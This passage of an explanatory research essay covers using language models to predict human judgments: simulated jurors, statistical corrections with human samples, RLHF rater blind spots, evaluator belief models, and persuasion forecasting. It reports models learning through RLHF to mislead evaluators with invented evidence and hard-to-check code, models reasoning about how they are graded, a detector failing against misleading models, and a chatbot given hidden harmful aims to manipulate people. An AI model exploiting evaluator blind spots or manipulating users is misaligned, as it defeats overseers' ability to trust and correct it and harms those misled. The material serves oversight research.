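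Harrington and Stillwell first let the models invent their own jurors. These included a 102-year-old marine biologist who also worked as a DJ, and Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. So they gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 each real participant's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education, and had the models answer as that person.

| Prediction | Average error | Average bias |
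|---|---|---|
| The human average for everyone | 2.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | +0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | −2.34 |

Harrington and Stillwell describe the 2.03 points by which people differed from their group's mean as a human noise floor. Guessing the group's mean for every juror, without knowing anything else about them, gives the same error. GPT-4.1 was given five facts about each juror and did worse. A predictor that could tell from a profile who would be stricter would do better than 2.03, so the figure is not a true floor.

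The constant guess is a poor simulation of a jury, though, because it gives every juror the same opinion. Predicting each juror's answer by picking another participant's at random would make the simulated jury vary exactly as much as a real one, but it would miss by about 2.9 points if the ratings are roughly bell-shaped. GPT-4.1 falls between these two methods. A low average error and a realistic spread are therefore separate goals, and a simulation needs to be checked for both.

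Claude's answers hardly varied in two of the four versions. When the confession named the accused or clearly pointed to them, Claude's average was 5.4 and people's was 5.9. When the confession left a blank or mentioned "the other person", people's average rose slightly to 6.3, but Claude's fell to 1.9. In these two versions, the standard deviation of people's ratings was between 2.2 and 2.7, depending on education, while Claude's was between 0.2 and 0.7. Claude sometimes cited the juror's education to justify its low score, but it gave almost the same score to jurors without a degree.

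Models' answers often vary less than people's. Hullman and colleagues cite half a dozen comparisons that found this, and it was also true of answers about how much notice a landlord should give.

Harrington and Stillwell then trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on their human data and reported much smaller errors. But they did not set aside any jurors for testing, so the model may have learned the answers it was tested on. They also trained it on average or most common answers, which could make its answers even less varied, much as Phi-4 learned to give the most common answer about fairness.

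### What a good average can hide

GPT-4.1's average bias in the jury study was almost zero because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but it still missed the typical juror by 2.5 points. Errors can also cancel between groups. GPT-4.1 rated the evidence 0.47 points too high for Hispanic jurors and 0.35 points too low for Black jurors, so using it to compare the two groups would have given an answer off by 0.82 points. Some of that error could be chance, since the study had only 113 Hispanic and 178 Black participants. The 14 non-binary participants barely affected the average bias, so it would still have been close to zero even if the model had been completely wrong about them.

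Comparisons are especially vulnerable to a model's errors. Suppose a model's predictions of donations to a charity are $5 too high for Democrats and $5 too low for Republicans. If there are equal numbers of each, the average prediction is exactly right. But if both groups actually give the same amount, the predictions will show a $10 gap that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. An analysis that used those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

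A model can also predict well overall but poorly on particular topics. Cui and colleagues, whose work Hullman and colleagues review, found that models reproduced 77% of the main effects in earlier studies, but only 42% when the studies concerned socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

Nobody knows in advance which of these problems will occur in a new case. Claude's two sets of jury results show how much a small change in wording can affect its accuracy. A researcher who tested it only on confessions that clearly implicated the accused would have found an error of half a point in the average. Replacing a name with "the other person" raised the error to more than four points.

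### Correcting the model with a human sample

A small random sample of people can correct a model's average without any assumption that the model is accurate. Suppose that the housing office has a model predict how each of its 10,000 tenants will rate the fairness of an allocation, from 1 to 7. The predictions average 3.9. The office then asks 200 tenants, chosen at random, for their real ratings. These average 3.4, while the model's predictions for the same 200 tenants average 3.8. The model was therefore 0.4 points too high on the sample, and the office subtracts this error from the overall average:

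corrected average = 3.9 − (3.8 − 3.4) = 3.5

The office could also start from the tenants' own average of 3.4. The model predicts that these 200 tenants are slightly harder to please than tenants in general, with an average rating of 3.8 rather than 3.9. Adding the 0.1 difference to 3.4 gives the same 3.5. The model's tendency to predict ratings that are too high doesn't affect this result, because it raises both predictions equally.

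This removes the model's bias on average over many possible samples, but it doesn't make every estimate more precise. Let σ² be the variance of the tenants' ratings, and suppose that the model's predictions have the same variance. With n tenants in the sample, the variance of the human average is

σ² / n

With a very large number of predictions, almost all the uncertainty in the corrected average comes from the difference between each tenant's rating and the model's prediction. If ratings and predictions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the corrected average is

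(2 − 2ρ) × σ² / n

This is smaller than the first figure only if ρ is above 0.5. If the model's predictions are uncorrelated with the tenants' ratings, the variance doubles. The office would then be as uncertain as if it had asked only 100 tenants, and would do better to ignore the model.

### Giving the model less weight

The office can avoid this problem by using only part of the correction:

weighted average = 3.4 + w × (3.9 − 3.8)

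With a weight w of 1, this is the simple correction, and with a weight of 0 it is the human average alone. When the spreads are equal, the variance is

(1 + w² − 2wρ) × σ² / n

The best weight is then ρ, which reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) × σ² / n. Since ρ² can't be negative, this is never larger than the variance of the human average. ρ no longer has to exceed 0.5, so even a weak model helps a little. If ρ is 0.3, for example, the estimate becomes 3.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 3.43. If the model's predictions vary less than people's answers, the best weight is larger, because each point of difference between predictions then corresponds to a larger difference between answers.

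The table shows how many tenants the office would have to ask to get the same precision without a model.

| Correlation between model and people | Simple correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

In practice, the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. That gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 under the formula, adjusted for the number of predictions, so the simple correction would have made the estimate worse. In another project, adding predictions to 100 human survey responses helped at most as much as surveying 14 more people.

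GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.95 on moral scenarios is not comparable, because it was measured against averages over many people, which are much less noisy than single answers. The office could also expect a higher correlation if it compared many allocations and asked a panel of tenants about each one.

Hullman and colleagues object that measuring the model's error accurately requires a fairly large human sample, which may already be enough to answer the question. If the standard deviation of the tenants' ratings is 1.5 points, 200 tenants give an average that is accurate to within about 0.21 points. Adding a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.35 with those ratings would improve this to about 0.19. The extra work makes sense when each human answer is expensive or when the model is unusually good. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka,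 2026) offers software that helps researchers choose a method and divide a budget between people and predictions.

The method also requires the 200 tenants to be a random sample of the same 10,000, unless the office knows how to reweight them. If only annoyed tenants reply, the correction will make the estimate worse. The office must not use the same 200 answers to train the model or improve its instructions, because the model's error on them would then look too small.

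The correction fixes only the average it was calculated for. Adding 2.34 points to all of Claude's jury ratings would remove its overall bias, but the ratings would then be about 1.8 points too high when the confession clearly implicated the accused and 2.1 points too low when it didn't. If 1% of the tenants use a wheelchair, a random sample of 200 will include about two of them, far too few to show whether the model misjudges that group, so the office would have to sample wheelchair users separately.

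### Choosing what to test on people

A safer use of models is to choose which ideas to test on people. A health agency with 100 draft messages could have a model predict the effect of each one, then run a proper experiment with the five it predicts will work best. If the model is wrong, the agency has wasted some effort, but it won't act on a false result.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, recommend this use for experiments in which groups discuss a decision, since these are expensive to run. They had GPT-4o repeat three foreign-policy experiments, including one on whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost. The simulated groups responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. Six comparisons are too few to establish how often the directions would match in new experiments.

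The agency should not keep every message for which the simulation finds a statistically significant effect. In Cui and colleagues' work, models reproduced up to 81% of the significant effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. Suppose that 10 of the 100 messages work. At those rates, the model would select 8 of them along with 75 that don't work, so about 10% of the selected messages would be effective, the same as in a random selection. Ranking messages by the size of the predicted effect is more promising, since GPT-4's estimates in the 70 survey experiments were too large but mostly in the right order.

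### Checks before relying on a model

Anyone who plans to rely on a model's predictions should first test it on cases it can't have seen. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies that compared models with people found only one that used new scenarios. Vivalt set a good example by using only results released after the training cutoff and having the models flag any they recalled. The housing office could test its model on allocations whose ratings it has never published.

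Researchers should then reword the questions, both in ways that change the meaning, to see whether the model's predictions shift as people's answers do, and in ways that don't, to check that the predictions stay the same. The order of the questions is worth changing too. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated comments for hate speech. Their scores ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people's ratings did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the order of the questions affected models and people differently.

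Sachdeva and Boudol also found that how the models' ratings differed from people's depended on which group a comment was about. A model's errors therefore need to be checked separately for each group that a decision affects, as does whether its predictions vary as much as the group's answers. If a model's individual errors are as large as GPT-4.1's were in the jury study, it takes about 150 people from a group to measure the model's average error for that group to within half a point.

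The model also has to beat a trivial guess on the same cases. For individual ratings, the guess is the average rating, which beat all three models in the jury study. For experiments, it is that the treatment has no effect, and for reworded questions, it is that people will answer as they did to the original wording. Calculating the guess takes minutes, and would have shown that a correlation of 0.99 on the original moral scenarios meant very little.

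Finally, the office should repeat all of this whenever the model changes. Bickley warns that companies can alter or withdraw models without notice, and Harrington and Stillwell say the versions they used in their first trials are no longer available through the standard interfaces. A newer version may well be better, as most were at forecasting economic studies, but GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at rating most exam questions. If the office keeps its human answers, it can test each new version against them without another survey, as long as tenants' views haven't changed. It should keep those answers private, because otherwise they could end up in the next model's training data.

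## Why does supervising AI depend on knowing where people err?

Companies use people's ratings to train AI systems, so the raters' mistakes affect what the systems learn. If raters overlook an error, the system gets the same reward as for a correct answer, and further training can make that kind of error more common. Supervisors therefore need to predict which errors people will miss, much as a teacher might predict which exam questions students will get wrong.

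### Training from human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, or say which of two answers is better. Training takes far more ratings than people could give, so the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. The first model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the first model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

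Imagine a pharmacy chatbot whose raters spend a minute on each answer. One answer gives the right dose but sounds unsure and refers the customer to the leaflet, and it gets 6 out of 10. Another confidently gives the wrong dose and cites a study that doesn't exist. It gets 8, because the raters don't have time to look up the study. From ratings like these, the reward model learns that confidence and citations earn high scores. Although nobody has told the chatbot to deceive anyone, training then makes it sound more confident and cite more studies, whether or not its doses become more accurate.

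The problem grows as AI systems take on work that raters can't fully check. Researchers call methods for supervising such work "scalable oversight." *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, applies the term to tasks where "expertise, cost, or time" limits human evaluation.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training of this kind makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.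 In the programming task, a model wrote a short program. Ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests.

The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. They earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest official tests for its problem. The table shows how the evaluators' judgments changed. Its figures for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model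 got wrong.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after | Change in overall approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but evaluators approved more of them. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have done better by tossing a coin. The evaluators took care, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

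The evaluators' comments help explain what training changed. Before training, the reading model often argued for a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The programming model wrote more tangled code after training, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of following the logic, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. One program that passed all of the evaluator's tests passed only 27% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its mistake was easy to find because the code was divided into clear parts.

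Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. These models answered more questions correctly and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem was therefore mainly the reward, not the training method itself.

Other researchers had built a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model trained to write them when given a secret signal, but an improved version did little better than guessing on the models that had learned through RLHF to mislead.

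The experiment used small models, and its evaluators had little time and no AI assistance, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in current systems. It does show that the effect can arise without any instruction to mislead. The training also needed little information about the evaluators. Whether a program passed the two easy tests had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts and 0.49 between an evaluator's verdict and the truth. This crude rule predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator's verdict did, and training on it was enough to produce programs that fooled the evaluators.

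### Correcting for the errors people miss

If supervisors know how often people miss each kind of error, they can try to correct the ratings. Suppose evaluators notice 80% of visible errors, such as a misspelt name, and 20% of hidden ones, such as a false statistic. Answer A has one visible error and answer B has two hidden ones.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 1 | 2 |
| Average number noticed | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
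| Corrected with the right rates | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 |
| Corrected with a hidden rate of 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 |

Without a correction, B looks better, and training would favour answers like it. Dividing the number of errors people notice by the correct detection rates restores the true counts. But if the supervisors think that people notice half of all hidden errors, B looks better again. The two answers tie at an estimate of 40%, and any higher estimate ranks them in the wrong order. If nobody ever notices a hidden error, no correction can recover it.

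Even the right rates are of little use with a single evaluator, because one person notices a whole number of errors, not an average like 0.4. This person has a 64% chance of finding nothing wrong with B and an 80% chance of spotting the error in A, so B still looks better 51% of the time. With 20 evaluators, the corrected totals put the answers in the right order about 94% of the time. This assumes that the evaluators miss errors independently. If they all have the same gap in their knowledge, adding more evaluators with that gap won't help.

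Evaluators' error rates also change as the model is trained. In the programming experiment, evaluators caught 70% of the original model's wrong programs but only 52% of the trained model's. A correction for their errors based on the 70% figure would have been out of date by the end of training.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A more general approach is to build an evaluator model, an explicit account of what a person sees, believes and misses. Lang and Forré (2025) develop the theory in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be grasping it, and people rated it well. Taking those ratings at face value rewards the hand for being in front of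 the ball. Someone who knows that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball can conclude that they value grasping, and reward that instead.

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its *features*, such as "grasps the ball" or "contains a hidden error", and assume that a person's values add up across them:

true value = Σ (amount of the feature present × value of the feature)

evaluator's score = Σ (amount the evaluator believes is present × value of the feature)

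The two formulas differ only in the amount of each feature. The *human belief model* has four parts: the list of features, a rule for how much of each is really present, a rule for how much the evaluator will believe is present, and the set of values the evaluator might plausibly hold. With this model and the scores, a researcher can work out what the evaluator values and then judge what the AI really did.

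The two answers fit this scheme. On average, evaluators believe that A contains 0.8 visible errors and B contains 0.4 hidden ones. If they score A at −0.8 and B at −0.4, they must value each error of either kind at −1. The true values are therefore −1 for A and −2 for B.

Sometimes the scores leave more than one possibility open. If every video appears to show the robot both grasping the ball and lifting it, and each gets a score of 10, grasping could be worth 10 and lifting nothing, or each could be worth 5. Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*:

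ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here V is the set of plausible values, E turns values into the evaluator's scores, and Λ turns the same values into the true value of each behaviour. The kernel, ker(E), contains every change in values that leaves all the scores the same. The ambiguity is the effect such changes could have on the true value of the AI's behaviour.

One more video can remove the ambiguity. If the evaluator believes that the robot in it grasps the ball without lifting it, and gives the video a score of 4, then grasping is worth 4 and lifting is worth 6. This works even if the belief is false, as long as the researcher knows what the evaluator believed. A model with no ambiguity left is *complete*. A model is guaranteed to be complete if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed they were seeing.

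Nobody has an exact list of the features in an evaluator's head, so Lang and Forré replace exact knowledge with a weaker condition. A substitute model *covers* the true model if it can represent every combination of true values and scores that the true model allows. If the substitute is also complete, a researcher can use it instead and still infer the right values.

The substitute's features may differ from the evaluator's. If the evaluator thinks only of "hidden errors", the substitute could separate false statements from invented quotations, provided that weighted sums can translate its features into the evaluator's in a way that also fits the evaluator's beliefs. A more detailed list of features requires more information from the scores. If the list has ten kinds of hidden error, the researcher needs feedback varied enough to determine the value of all ten.

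Lang and Forré suggest building such a substitute from a large AI model, whose internal representations may already contain the concepts people use. Their paper is theoretical, and this proposal is preliminary and untested on real evaluators. The main theory also assumes that people can put an exact number on everything they see and that the researcher has all these numbers. With covering, the researcher doesn't need to know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, but the substitute still has to fit them. In the two-answer example it didn't fit, and putting one rate at 0.5 instead of 0.2 was enough to reverse the result.

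### Sending likely mistakes to a second check

A less demanding use is to predict where evaluators will go wrong and check those cases again. In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. A supervisor who knew this could automatically run every approved program on large numbers. Having another student check each program for ten minutes would be less useful, because that student would probably write the same simple tests.

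The benefit depends on how well a model can pick out the mistakes. If 80 of 800 approved programs are wrong and there is enough money to check 160 thoroughly, a random selection would contain about 16 of the wrong ones. When Chen and colleagues used models to select a fifth of a set of exam questions for review, they found 41% of the questions that poorly separated stronger students from weaker ones. At the same success rate, the 160 checks would find 33 of the wrong programs and miss 47. Models are weak at predicting which questions people find hard, so there is little reason to expect much better.

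Some checks should therefore stay random. Random checks can reveal mistakes that neither evaluators nor the model expected, and they show whether evaluators are missing more errors as training goes on.

### Choosing explanations that evaluators can check

Supervisors can also ask the AI for answers in a form that makes errors easier to see. Based on the programming experiment, they could ask for code in clear, separate parts. For a question about a long passage, they could ask for the exact sentences the AI relies on, so that evaluators spend their three minutes reading those instead of searching for them. This would expose invented quotations but not real sentences taken out of context, which the trained reading model also used to mislead people.

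A clear or convincing explanation may not help people find errors. Marusich and colleagues found that neutral explanations made people follow an AI's advice more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The test of an explanation should be how well it helps evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose one style of explanation leads them to approve 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. They would then judge 70% of an evenly mixed set correctly. A drier style that leads them to approve 85% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones would raise this to 80%.

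Measuring this requires answers that the supervisors already know to be correct or incorrect. A model could save some of the testing by predicting which style will work best. But if developers then reward the AI for explanations that evaluators approve of, they recreate the original problem.

### Predicting what experts think of research

AI companies want to automate part of their safety research, but they often can't quickly measure whether a proposed study is worth doing. They usually ask experienced researchers, who have little time to spare. A model that could predict those researchers' opinions might give feedback in their place.

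In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety studies, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The model has to pick the proposal that researcher scored higher.

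Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. The other 18 models all scored close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance.

Even Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of skill. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. These gains make pure luck less likely.

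Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among strongly confident judgments made after discussion, and higher still for pairs that also had a clear gap in scores. The 77% therefore applies to pairs chosen because somebody had a firm opinion about them. For a typical pair, there may be hardly any shared expert opinion to predict.

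Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty.

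Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with research. Their stated probabilities shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but with only 18 such pairs, that is about three more correct answers. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. Often the models just looked for techniques that a particular researcher seemed to like.

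A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models reasoned briefly and could not search the web. More effort might raise both figures, but it might also change which proposal the experts prefer, and then the current labels would no longer be the right target.

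Models do much better on questions that can be settled by results rather than opinions. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments for eight AI research problems while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5's overall result was better than the combined result of the best human expert on each problem. It could match the experts' score with less than half the computing time, although the plausible range runs from a slight advantage to a fourfold one. In a separate project at Anthropic, AI agents looked for ways to reduce faults such as deception in other models, and their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

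A model may therefore be good at research but poor at predicting what researchers will say about it. Citations are no better a substitute for results than what researchers say. *TastyBench* reports that models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gather citations, but its authors suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

For oversight, a model's agreement with experts is useful mainly for forecasting their judgments. If the model predicts that experts will reject a proposal it rates as excellent, the company has a case worth testing in an actual experiment. Replacing the experts with their predicted opinions would hide such disagreements and reproduce the experts' misreadings.

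### Could a model use this knowledge against its evaluators?

An AI system that can predict which errors people overlook could hide its own mistakes among them. A system trained to predict evaluators' judgments might learn that they rarely test programs with large numbers, and then write programs that fail only on large numbers. On this view, developers should avoid giving models this ability.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is a good reply to part of this objection. Nobody described the evaluators to the models or told the models to mislead anyone, and the programming model had no access to the tests that the evaluators would write. Training made rewarded outputs more common, and those included wrong programs that looked right. Keeping information about human weaknesses from the models would not have prevented this, and it would have left the supervisors knowing less about what to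 check.

But explicit knowledge could still make things worse. Training by trial and error takes many attempts to find the weaknesses that the reward happens to expose. A model that understands people could work out a new weakness from a description of the evaluator and exploit it on the first attempt. Recent models do reason about how their work will be judged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model's written reasoning considers how it will be graded or rewarded. Such reasoning can be harmless, just as a student can think about the marking scheme without cheating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the later GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, and it concerns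 AI graders rather than people.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the evaluator model separate from the system it helps to supervise. They can use the evaluator's predictions of human error to choose which answers get a second check, without showing those predictions to the supervised system or training it on them. This separation can't be complete, because a general-purpose model may learn a great deal about human error from ordinary text. The second check must therefore be hard to pass with a wrong answer, even for a system that expects it. Testing a program on thousands of randomly chosen inputs meets that standard much better than giving a student ten minutes to judge it.

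## Does the same ability help AI manipulate people?

An AI system that can predict what changes people's minds could use that ability to manipulate them. But so far, models seem to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and they forecast individual changes of mind with only moderate accuracy. A model can also learn to manipulate people without being asked to predict anything, if its training rewards it for pleasing them.

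### Persuading, misleading and manipulating

Suppose a customer tells a pharmacy's chatbot that she is always tired. The chatbot persuades her if it recommends iron tablets and gives sound reasons she can weigh for herself. It misleads her if it says that 60% of users felt better but leaves out that 55% of people who took a dummy pill did too. It manipulates her if it uses her stated fear of losing her job to sell her the tablets.

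A message can do more than one of these at once. It can also mislead by mistake, or manipulate using only true statements. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in people's beliefs, desires or emotions and steers them away from rational thinking. It treats whether such influence is wrong as a separate question. By this definition, a chatbot with a hidden aim that frightened the customer into seeing a doctor would be manipulating her, even if she was better off as a result.

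Most experiments measure only how far people's opinions move, so they cannot tell manipulation from honest persuasion.

An AI system can become more influential in two ways. It can predict how well several messages will work and send the most promising one, or its developers can reward it whenever people react well, which leads it to produce successful messages more often without explicitly predicting their effects.

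### Do models change their minds as people do?

A manipulator could try out messages on a model and keep the ones that change the opinion it states. The Reddit experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that this would work badly. When models played the people who had posted an opinion, their reactions to replies agreed only slightly with those of the real posters. The experiment measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like the weighted kappa used for exam questions, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but counts every disagreement equally.

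Half of the replies had changed the poster's view, so chance agreement was 50%. GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models, matching the posters 59% of the time (kappa 0.178). GPT-4o mini did worst, at 54% (kappa 0.079). The models agreed more with one another than with the posters, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55, so testing a message on several models would partly repeat the same mistakes.

The table shows how some features of a post or reply were related to whether the reply changed the poster's mind. A figure above 1 means a change of mind was more likely when the feature was stronger, and a figure below 1 means it was less likely.

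| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Confident wording in the reply | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Lists or bullet points in the reply | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| "I" and "my" in the post | 0.99 | 1.16 |

People responded well to new material, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Formatting had about the same effect on both groups, although Chen and colleagues describe the models as more responsive to it. The effect was statistically significant only for the models, which had eight sets of answers and so gave the analysis more data.

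The models also gave emotional appeals too little weight. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded the posters 42% of the time, but persuaded the models only 24% of the time on average. Only about 60 of some 6,000 replies were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The models gave too much weight to claims of expertise or personal experience. A manipulator who trusted the models' reactions would probably write messages that sounded authoritative and repeated the reader's own terms, and miss some that work better on people.

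However, reacting as the poster is a different task from predicting the poster's reaction. When the models made that prediction as outside observers, most of the features influenced them more like they influence people, but the models also shifted towards "not persuaded" and predicted far too few changes of mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was right 54% of the time when it played the poster and 53% as an observer.

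### Forecasting measured changes in belief

Shen and colleagues tested forecasts against measured changes in opinion. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK talk to GPT-4o about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as promoting risky investments) or benign. Before and after the conversation, people rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100. Four models then forecast the second rating from the first rating and the conversation.

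The forecast changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the real ones. GPT-4o was the most accurate and missed by 14.3 points on average. But people's ratings moved by only about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would have produced an average error of about 16. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 did no better, missing by 15.9 and 16.6 points. The correlations may also overstate the models' skill, because the models knew everyone's starting point, and a person who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

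Adding each person's age, personality scores and other details hardly improved the models' forecasts. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved noticeably, from 0.38 to 0.42. This limits tailored manipulation, which depends on knowing what will work on a particular person. The models also read the whole conversation before making their forecasts, whereas a manipulator has to choose a message before seeing the reply.

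Human professionals are no better at predicting what will persuade people. Political practitioners and ordinary people both did barely better than chance when they predicted which of 172 political messages would persuade voters, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*. The high correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the results of survey experiments looks far more impressive, but those experiments covered many different subjects, while a campaign has to choose between messages with the same aim.

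### What a forecast is worth

Even a weak forecast has some value to a manipulator who can write many messages. Suppose that the forecasts and the real effects both follow a bell curve, and that their correlation is r. A message whose forecast is one standard deviation above average will then, on average, have a real effect r standard deviations above average. The highest of 16 forecasts is typically 1.77 standard deviations above average, so the expected gain from choosing that message is

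gain = 1.77 × r × standard deviation of the real effects

At a correlation of 0.1 the gain is 0.18 standard deviations, and at 0.5 it is 0.88.

How much this matters depends on how widely the messages differ. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed tests of 617 advertisements by Democratic and other left-leaning US campaigns, with more than 500,000 respondents. The table combines its results with the formula. All figures are percentage points of vote choice, measured straight after people saw the advertisement.

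| Election | Average effect | Standard deviation | Gain at r = 0.1 | Gain at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

These are small numbers, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside surveys. But a campaign that reaches millions of people could win a close election by choosing a better advertisement. Hewitt and colleagues also found that general theories, such as those about whether negative or emotional advertisements work better, explained little of why some advertisements worked better than others, and what worked in 2018 often failed in 2020.

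Better forecasts increase the gain more than extra messages do. Writing 1,000 messages instead of 16 raises the 1.77 in the formula to 3.24, which less than doubles the gain. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the gain by five.

The alternative is to test the messages on people, which takes large samples. If the messages' real effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a simple survey with 1,000 respondents per message would give results that correlate with the real effects at only about 0.3. A model that predicted the effects equally well would let a campaign with 16 messages skip 16,000 interviews. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that it can be best to spend more than 10% of an advertising budget on such tests, so a model that replaced them would be most useful to people who cannot afford them.

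The same formula applies to someone who oversees an AI system and can check only a few of its outputs. If the overseer picks the output with the highest predicted harm out of 16, that output will be 0.18 standard deviations more harmful than average when the correlation between predicted and actual harm is 0.1, and 0.88 when it is 0.5. Now suppose there are many outputs and the overseer has time to check the fifth with the highest predicted harm. At a correlation of 0.5, the overseer would catch about 43% of the most harmful fifth, but at 0.1 only 24%, compared with 20% by checking at random.

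### Learning to manipulate from approval

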